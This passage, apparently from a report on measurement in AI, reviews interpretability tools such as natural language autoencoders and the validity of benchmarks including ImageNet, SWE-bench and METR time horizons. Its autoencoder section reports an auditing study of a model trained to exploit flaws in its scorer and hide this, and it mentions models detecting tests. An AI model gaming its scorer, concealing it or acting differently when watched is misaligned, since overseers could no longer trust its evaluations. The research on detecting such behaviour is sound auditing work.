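Here norm rescales the activations, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activations into scores for words. The highest-scoring words are the reading. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens gave words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The Jacobian lens has a clearer measurand than a sparse autoencoder, because its formula defines an average influence on the model's words. It involves no training from a random starting point, so repeated calculations should differ only if researchers change the prompts or the method. Gurnee and colleagues tried several such changes and report that their qualitative results held up. The lens is still an approximation, and in the example, the average slope of 2 is wrong for both prompts. It covers only concepts that correspond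 to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues also claim that these words name the concepts the model is reasoning with. When they intervened to suppress the part of the activations that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. This is evidence that the suppressed part matters for reasoning, but it does not show that every word in a reading names such a concept.

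### Descriptions in ordinary language

Other tools use a language model to describe activations in words. To make an activation oracle, researchers train a copy of a language model to answer questions about activations that they insert into its input. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training such copies of four models on about a million examples.

A correct answer from an oracle can be hard to interpret because the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations and then answered from that text, as any reader could (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). The answer can also depend on the wording of the question, including the order of the options. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask which of two situations a model believes it is in. It asks the question with the options in both orders and averages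 the results, just as one might weigh an object in each pan of a balance.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that explains activations without using questions. One copy of the model turns an activation vector into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation vector. Training reduces the difference between the original vector and the reconstruction. A natural language autoencoder thus resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a short text in place of the features. The reconstructions account for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

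Training does not reward the descriptions for being true, and many of their statements are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can check statements about the text the model was reading, and they found that statements about its general theme were more reliable than those about names and details. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking the resulting hypotheses by other means.

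The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a stress test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Before the main training, natural language autoencoders normally learn from descriptions that Claude has written. The researchers asked Claude to write false ones instead. After training, the autoencoder given false descriptions accounted for 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. In the normal autoencoder, only 7.6% of the claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training.

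A false description can work because the two copies of the model only need to agree on a code. Two people who both call red things "blue" can still tell each other the colour of a traffic light. The descriptions also usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and an autoencoder that started from descriptions of the last token alone accounted for 67% of the variation.

The post's experiments used a small model and a fifth of the usual documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Its claims about themes were plausible 64% of the time, but its claims about details only 24%. It also rebuilt the activations less accurately than the one for Qwen. Training did remove irrelevant material. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial description, it disappeared from the output within 100 steps.

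Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the tools on a task with a known answer. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. Another language model, the auditor, had to discover the cause of this behaviour. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could succeed even without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when the auditor could search just the initial training documents, which described the supposed flaws, searching worked well on its own and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions added nothing.

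This is good evidence that the descriptions can help an auditor, but weaker evidence that they report what is in a particular activation vector. The copy that wrote the descriptions started with the altered model's parameters, so it already contained some information about the supposed flaws and might have mentioned them for that reason.

### Microscopes and independent methods

Biologists faced a similar problem with microscopes, since a structure in an image may come from sample preparation or the optics. In his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed small dense bodies that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. Biologists also looked at the platelets with a fluorescence microscope and used a tiny grid with labelled squares to find the same place in both images. The bodies appeared in the same positions.

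An electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through the sample, while a fluorescence microscope uses light that the sample gives off. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if such different physical processes produced the same false pattern. He also trusted microscopes because people had made the grid by shrinking a large drawing, so they knew what it should look like, and because biologists can inject fluid into a cell and watch what happens.

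Interpretability has counterparts to the grid and the injection. Researchers can test their tools on artificial activations and on models with a planted motive, where the answer is known, and they can alter activations and observe the output. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a text description of the model's activations, changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that even successful interventions can support incompatible explanations, because several pathways in a network may each be able to produce the same behaviour.

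An equivalent of the two microscopes is harder to find here, because sparse autoencoders, the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders all start from the same recorded activations. The recordings are exact, so the danger is that the tools share mistaken assumptions. Sparse autoencoders and the lens both treat concepts as directions whose effects add together. Language models write both the labels for sparse autoencoder features and the longer descriptions from natural language autoencoders, and they may fill gaps in both with the same plausible guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between their descriptions and the features of sparse autoencoders, but both tools are trained to rebuild activations.

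The methods are still partly independent. The lens depends on how later layers respond to an activation, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder learns only from the activations. Researchers can also check a hypothesis outside the network. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language.

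This check resembles Hacking's second microscope more closely than agreement between two autoencoders does, because the training files existed before anyone looked at an activation. It confirms a cause of the model's behaviour, but not every statement in the descriptions. Researchers would need many such cases, including failures, to estimate how often the descriptions lead to the right cause.

### Modelling first and reading afterwards

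Training a sparse autoencoder is a form of modelling. Researchers assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions and fit the directions to many examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat every explanation of a network as a simplified model, state its uncertainty, and test it against alternatives such as random networks.

After training, researchers keep the encoder fixed and use it to compute feature strengths for new texts. The chip in a digital thermometer also applies a fixed rule, but engineers could calibrate it against known temperatures, while researchers have no known features of a language model to calibrate the encoder against. A strength of 5 for feature 14,931 is an exact result of the calculation, but what it measures depends on the autoencoder. If the feature reappears in nearly every training run, it is reasonable to call the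 strength a measurement of how far the activations extend in a reproducible direction, though the feature's label remains a hypothesis about what that direction represents.

The Jacobian lens comes closer to a measuring instrument, as long as researchers claim only that it measures average influence on the model's words. When a tool produces descriptions in sentences instead of numbers, researchers can get a number by counting. To detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled descriptions at 50 points in each conversation and counted the conversation if any of them mentioned such a suspicion. With this rule, a false alarm in 1% of descriptions would flag about 40% of conversations if the errors were independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the figures only to compare conditions, as people compared temperatures before thermometers had fixed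 points, and do not claim that a result of 20% means the model believes with 20% probability that it is being tested.

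## Benchmarks from ImageNet to language model tests

Interpretability tools take readings from inside a network, whereas a benchmark measures the whole system using only its answers. The model is therefore the object being measured, rather than the instrument, as the classifier was when it measured fields in the crop-burning trial. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that benchmarks are measuring instruments for how well a model predicts on a specified problem. Any further claim based on a score depends on additional conditions, which researchers have to state and support with evidence.

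A predictive benchmark consists of a learning problem, data divided into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric and a public leaderboard. In one called MNIST, programs identify handwritten digits in small greyscale images, and the best now get about 99.87% right. The format goes back to the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded AI researchers who promised far more than they delivered, and it wanted to know whether they were making progress. It published data for narrow problems and tested the researchers' programs on data they had not seen.

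### What a score estimates

Suppose a model f answers n evaluation examples, and ℓ is its error on one of them. The empirical error is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of wrong answers. The expected error is the average over the whole population from which the examples came:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

If a language model answers 400 of 500 exam questions correctly, its score on those questions is exactly 80%. Uncertainty comes in when someone uses this score to estimate how the model would do on all questions of the same kind. The standard error is then

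√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. Suppose a second model gets 77% on the same questions. If the two scores were independent, the difference of 3 points would have a standard error of 2.6. Comparing the models question by question is more precise. If only the first model was right on 40 questions and only the second on 25, the standard error is 1.6 points, though chance could still explain the difference.

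These calculations cover only one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's three conditions for this step, that the test is large enough. The examples must also be independent random draws from one population, and the model must be independent of them, which rules out training it on the test questions. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice. But if someone took 500 questions from a convenient website, it is unclear what population the 1.8 points refer to.

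Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measurements M(F) of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. They discuss five inferences:

| Inference | What it claims | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new data of the same kind | Test data that are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough |
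| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Stable performance on related problems and data, and metrics that are informative about one another |
| Conceptualization | It would do as well on the task in general, such as classifying images | A problem, data and metric that adequately represent the task |
| Predictability | No model could do better than the best ones tested | Diverse models, enough data and measurements of all relevant features |
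| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | A rule that reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups and has no harmful wider effects |

More ambitious claims generally also require the conditions for the earlier steps. For example, someone who chooses a medical program because of its benchmark score relies on generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization even before considering fairness.

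### Whether validity belongs to the test or to the claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka take this approach from psychology, where researchers disagree about what validity is. Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute it measures causes the score. The wall thermometer is valid in this sense because the temperature moves the alcohol. Michael Kane argued in 2013 that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted or used. A reading of 21 can then be good evidence that the room is warm but poor evidence that the heating works, since the sun may have warmed the room.

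The two views lead to different conclusions when a score predicts something for an unexpected reason. Suppose language models that score high on a puzzle test also write good code, but only because both abilities improve with the amount of computation used in training. Under Kane's view, a developer can use the puzzle score to predict code quality as long as there is evidence that the relationship will continue. But the test does not measure coding ability under Borsboom's view, because coding ability has no effect on the puzzle answers.

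Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane but regard the two views as complementary. They take Borsboom's to describe what validity is and Kane's to describe how people can justify a claim. This approach works well for predictive performance, because a system's answers plainly cause its score. It works less well for "reasoning" or "intelligence", because an argument can support many predictions about a system without showing that a single attribute lies behind them. Borsboom's condition, which resembles the one Boge sets for instruments, requires such an attribute.

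### ImageNet on new photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. In its best-known challenge, programs assigned each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, and the lowest reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Because researchers had used the same test images for years, they might have been fitting their programs to those particular images, although many took the falling error rate as progress in image classification generally.

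In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time, and had paid workers check them under much the same instructions. The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the resulting 10,000 images.

| Network | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
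|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues divide the change in a network's error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are the errors on the old and new test images, and L_D and L_D′ are the expected errors on the populations those images were drawn from. The first part reflects adaptation to the old images, the second reflects a difference between the populations, and the third reflects chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about 1 percentage point at most.

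If adaptation were the main cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, since their developers could build on years of results from the old images. In fact they lost slightly less. The new accuracy was roughly

1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so a network with 80% on the original test would get 68.6% on the new one, a loss of 11.4 points, while a network with 60% would lose 13.6. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably a little harder. They can't exclude the possibility that adaptation had raised every network's original score by about the same amount.

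Another experiment showed how much the choice of images matters. Several workers had looked at each photograph, and Recht and colleagues calculated the share who selected it as an example of its category. They then built three test sets from the same pool of photographs and removed mislabelled images by hand.

| Average share of workers who selected an image | Change in accuracy from the original test |
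|---|---|
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |

The 14-point difference between the first and last rows is about as large as the whole range of accuracy among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The definition of image classification doesn't specify how easily people must recognise the photographs. A score of 82.9% is therefore correct for one set of images, but "accuracy at classifying images" is as imprecisely defined a measurand as "the temperature of the room".

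The ranking was much more stable. Scores on the new test are also roughly a linear function of scores on the original, which Žliobaitė's measurement stability allows. This relationship can't hold for every possible score, since it gives a negative accuracy for any network that scored below 18% on the original test. Recht and colleagues found a better fit after transforming the percentages.

Other researchers tested networks on different image collections and also found that accuracy changed greatly but rankings stayed stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which networks are better at classifying images, but not about their error rates in general. A reliable ranking can be a measurement, because metrologists' definition of a quantity includes properties that can only be ranked.

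Even the ranking depends somewhat on how the test is scored. About 20% of the images have several plausible labels but only one official one, so the challenge counts an answer as correct if the official label is among a program's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a program could get full credit for naming the right breed of schnauzer along with a tiger and a shovel, while another could get none for naming two similar breeds and the street sign behind the dog. When researchers used several expert labels for each image, the differences between the networks shrank.

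### Measuring how predictable lives are

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used a benchmark to learn about the world rather than about the models. The data came from a 15-year survey of more than 4,200 American families, and the 160 submitted models predicted outcomes for the children at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job.

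A low score could mean that such outcomes are inherently hard to predict, but it could also come from limits in the data. The survey data had three times as many features as families, and when researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found relevant facts that the survey had not recorded, such as one child's strong support network outside her immediate family. In another study, models predicted the hourly wages of people in their 40s much better, with a score of 0.53. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups.

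This benchmark's strengths are the opposite of ImageNet's. When researchers drew new samples from the test data, the model that best predicted school grades changed more than half the time. The ranking was therefore unreliable, but all the models predicted so poorly that this hardly affects the conclusion.

### What language model benchmarks claim to measure

Language model benchmarks are often named after something broader than their questions cover, such as reasoning or safety. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence that benchmarks measure these broader things. They searched 46,114 conference papers for language model benchmarks, screened the results with a language model and then by hand, and had 29 experts examine the 445 benchmarks that remained.

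About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Seventeen percent used at least some random sampling, which the formula for the standard error assumes.

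These percentages have some error. Two experts independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this means they agreed about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review. Still, errors of this size could hardly turn 16% into a majority.

A benchmark that samples problems poorly can miss specific weaknesses. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A language model could do well on AIME and still fail on similar problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues are more favourable about GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, which they consider generally valid for what it contains. Its developers also describe it as a test of informal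 reasoning, but a wrong answer could come from misreading the story, choosing the wrong calculation or adding incorrectly, and the score does not distinguish between these errors.

### Exams and personality tests written for people

Developers have also reported how their language models do on bar exams, university entrance tests and personality questionnaires. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

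Psychologists select the questions for a test by studying the answers of people from the population they want to assess. A simple model of the score X on one question is

X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the person's level of the trait, λ is how strongly the trait affects the answer to this question, α is a constant and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Suppose λ is 0.8 for people and 0 for language models. A high score is then evidence of a person's extraversion but not of a model's.

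Comparing the two groups requires measurement invariance. If g stands for the group, then

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the distribution of scores. Two test takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can test this by fitting the first equation to each group separately and comparing the values of α and λ.

Personality tests show what can go wrong without such a check. Many ask about both a trait and its opposite, such as being outgoing and being quiet, and reverse the scoring for the opposite. A language model that strongly agrees with both gets 5 points and 1 point, an average of 3. The human averages for the five traits in one widely used test lie between 2.89 and 3.66. A model can therefore seem to have an ordinary human personality while ignoring the content of the questions, and Sühr and colleagues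 report that even some of the larger models seem to answer this way.

Their argument is strong against claims about traits, but it does not refute narrower claims. A system that gets 80% on a bar exam did answer 80% of those questions correctly, but it is doubtful whether this shows that it can do a lawyer's work. Human candidates who pass usually have skills that the exam does not test, such as knowing not to invent court cases. Nobody can assume the same connection for language models, and a judge in Wyoming has sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated.

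Measurement invariance can also fail between two language models. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If every question has equal weight, one extra percentage point in law raises the overall score almost six times as much as one in chemistry. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it on legal texts, even if this did little to make it more intelligent.

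High correlations between benchmarks do not show what they measure either. If models that do well on established intelligence tests also do well on a new one, the tests may all reflect how much computation went into training. Sühr and colleagues recommend developing traits and tests specifically for AI systems, but it is not obvious what population to develop them on. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 language models, but many were variants of the same few, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,500 people would.

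### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Even a narrow claim about a score depends on correct marking. Suppose an exam has 500 questions and 10% of the answers in its key are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly disagrees with the key on 50 questions and scores 90%. A system that scores 95% must have matched the key on at least 25 of those 50, so it gave at least 25 wrong answers. It may have learned the key, or it may make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

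More questions would reduce the sampling error but leave this ceiling where it is. The faults also shrink differences, as labelling errors did in the crop-burning trial. With four options per question and randomly distributed mistakes, a system that is really right 80% of the time would score

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.727

so its distance from the flawless system shrinks from 20 points to about 17.

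Software benchmarks have a similar problem, because their answer keys are programs that test other programs. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects written in Python. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from a set of 1,699, with three experts reviewing each problem. An AI system receives a description of a fault and changes the code, and then hidden tests check whether the change works.

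OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution does not need | 35.5% | 49 |
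| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail the tests.

The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved without knowing the tests, a flawless programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there was little room for real improvement. But the review covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good solutions and to miss tests that accept bad ones, which a model would usually pass.

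OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew this advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

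The best system had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the system passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it passed at least 105. Some of these tests may accept incomplete solutions, but OpenAI's reviewers gave this as the fault in only 30 tasks by the agents' count and about 69 by the engineers'. So the system probably also passed some tests with unstated requirements, by guessing them from the surrounding code or remembering the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI did not name a replacement this time.

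Experts also make mistakes in mathematics, which seems less open to such disputes. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), correcting 135 and removing 12. Among the 50 research-level problems, the update corrected 12 and removed 7. An earlier entry in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a misstated sample problem that several models had solved correctly as written.

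backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. As with ImageNet, the level of the scores was less reliable than the order. The corrections also mean that nobody should compare a score on the old version directly with one on the new.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if a system has learned its questions or answers during training. This violates the condition that the model be independent of the test data. Language models learn from enormous collections of public text, so contamination can happen without anyone intending to cheat. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its problems and their original solutions come from public software projects.

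OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model prompt GPT-5.2 and systems from Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

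This is good evidence that contamination occurred, but it does not show how many points it added. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system can solve 60% of the problems by itself and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It scores

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

and overtakes an uncontaminated system that can solve 65%. Harder photographs lowered every network's ImageNet score by a similar amount, but contamination can affect one system much more than another and so reverse their order.

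A drop in scores on new questions is therefore not enough to show contamination. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which language models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K's, and they consider contamination the likely reason. But the ImageNet networks also did worse on new images, probably mainly because those images were harder. The evidence for contamination is stronger when some systems' scores drop much more than others', particularly if the developers of those systems had access to the old questions.

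Epoch AI can make such a comparison with FrontierMath because it keeps some problems secret. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, had access to 28 of 48 research-level problems and their solutions. OpenAI's model GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 in at least one of two runs. Five of these were among the 20 secret problems, a success rate of 25%, compared with 11% on the others. These results give no sign that OpenAI's access helped, but the numbers are small, and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

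Secret questions and regular replacements reduce contamination, but outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and no one can follow progress over time until each new set of questions is related to the old one. Secrecy also doesn't help if a system behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

### Contest, definition or measurement

Some of these problems would disappear if benchmarks were not measurements. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers may use any method that improves the score on a benchmark. This resembles the rules of a sport and has helped produce rapid progress. Sühr and colleagues accept that leaderboards are useful for ranking models but deny that this makes leaderboards measuring instruments. One could also treat a benchmark as a definition. Being good at the ImageNet task would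 then mean scoring well on ImageNet, and the score could never be wrong.

The software audits count against the second view. If SWE-bench Verified defined software repair, a repair that failed its tests would be a bad one, even if the software now worked perfectly. But the engineers judged that some of the tests were wrong, because they had a standard for working software that did not depend on the benchmark. Epoch AI could likewise correct its answers because the mathematics determined the right ones independently of the benchmark.

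The comparison with sport is more convincing, but a contest can include measurement. Runners' times in a race are measurements even though the purpose is to find a winner. The ImageNet networks stayed in almost the same order when tested on photographs that none of their developers had seen. Lasting differences between the networks explain this much better than luck in one competition, so the benchmark measures at least their order.

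There is less evidence of this kind for language models. According to Sühr and colleagues, rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data. ImageNet networks usually did, but companies choose their own data for language models, and these datasets are rarely the same. A model may then rank high because its company collected more material resembling the test, and the order could change on a different test of the same ability. The same objection applies to comparisons between language models and people. Researchers could repeat Recht's experiment for software by having engineers write several hundred new problems in private, checking the tests before any system sees them, and comparing the new ranking with the old one.

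## The time horizon and the Capabilities Index: scores placed on a common scale

A single benchmark covers only a limited range of ability. Very weak systems all score close to 0% on FrontierMath, and strong ones all score close to 100% on an easy test, however much they differ. To compare systems released years apart, researchers have to put results from easy and hard tests on a common scale. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, expresses results as a length of time, and Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into its Capabilities Index.

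### From successes and failures to minutes

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about 3 seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, which takes 8 hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

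METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the longer tasks and had its own employees do the shortest ones. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeeded in 30 minutes and 2 hours, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

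p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 0.5, so h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

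Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes, and its log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by 0.6 every time the task length doubles. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, which is 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.31 doublings below the horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore

60 / 2^2.31 ≈ 12 minutes

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With the same slope, the 99% horizon in the example would be 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

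A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. A system's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, and isn't 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people therefore only partly predicts how difficult it is for an AI system.

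### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI's index doesn't use human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles item response theory. Psychologists use this theory to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

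score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, systems with capabilities of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 would score 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%.

Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the values of C, D and α that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same benchmark can be compared through other models that link them, as long as enough models took several of the same benchmarks.

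The scores can't determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The published Capabilities Index differs from this scale in its zero and unit, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius.

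It would therefore be wrong to say that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as capable as GPT-4. But the increase in score from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is about five times the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and that ratio stays the same if the scale's zero and unit change.

METR's method also differs by fixing the difficulty of tasks in advance, so one system's horizon can be calculated without other systems' results. In a joint fit, by contrast, results from new systems can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of systems tested long before.

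### What is read off and what is calculated

METR's indications are the records of successful and failed attempts and the times people took. The horizon is a measurement outcome that METR infers from these records using the curve. For Epoch's index, the indications are the benchmark scores, and capability is a number in a model fitted to them. Boge's distinction between instruments and inference applies well here because both curves receive signals from an AI system only through the recorded results.

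How much the model contributes depends on how the lengths of the tasks compare with the horizon. If a suite contains many one-hour tasks and a system succeeds on half of them, the curve does little more than smooth the observed results. If a system succeeds on 80% of the longest tasks, the horizon is longer than any task in the suite, and its estimate depends on the curve's slope. If those longest tasks take 8 hours, the horizon is 40 hours with a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length and 88 hours with a slope of 0.4, and the suite has no tasks long enough to show which is right.

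This is why METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. The formula for a horizon has no upper limit, so it can still produce such values. METR added the warning in May 2026, along with its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A February progress report by METR (2026) had already called the suite "nearly saturated". The suite contained 31 tasks of at least 8 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of these.

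Epoch's index is uncertain at the top for a similar reason. If nearly every system scores close to zero on a new benchmark, its difficulty could lie almost anywhere above their capabilities. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks cover more of what researchers do, but where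 staff judge the results, the indication depends partly on their opinions.

### Revised readings for unchanged systems

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. It then remeasured 14 systems. The horizons below are in minutes.

| System | Old suite | New suite | Change |
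|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, a version from 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

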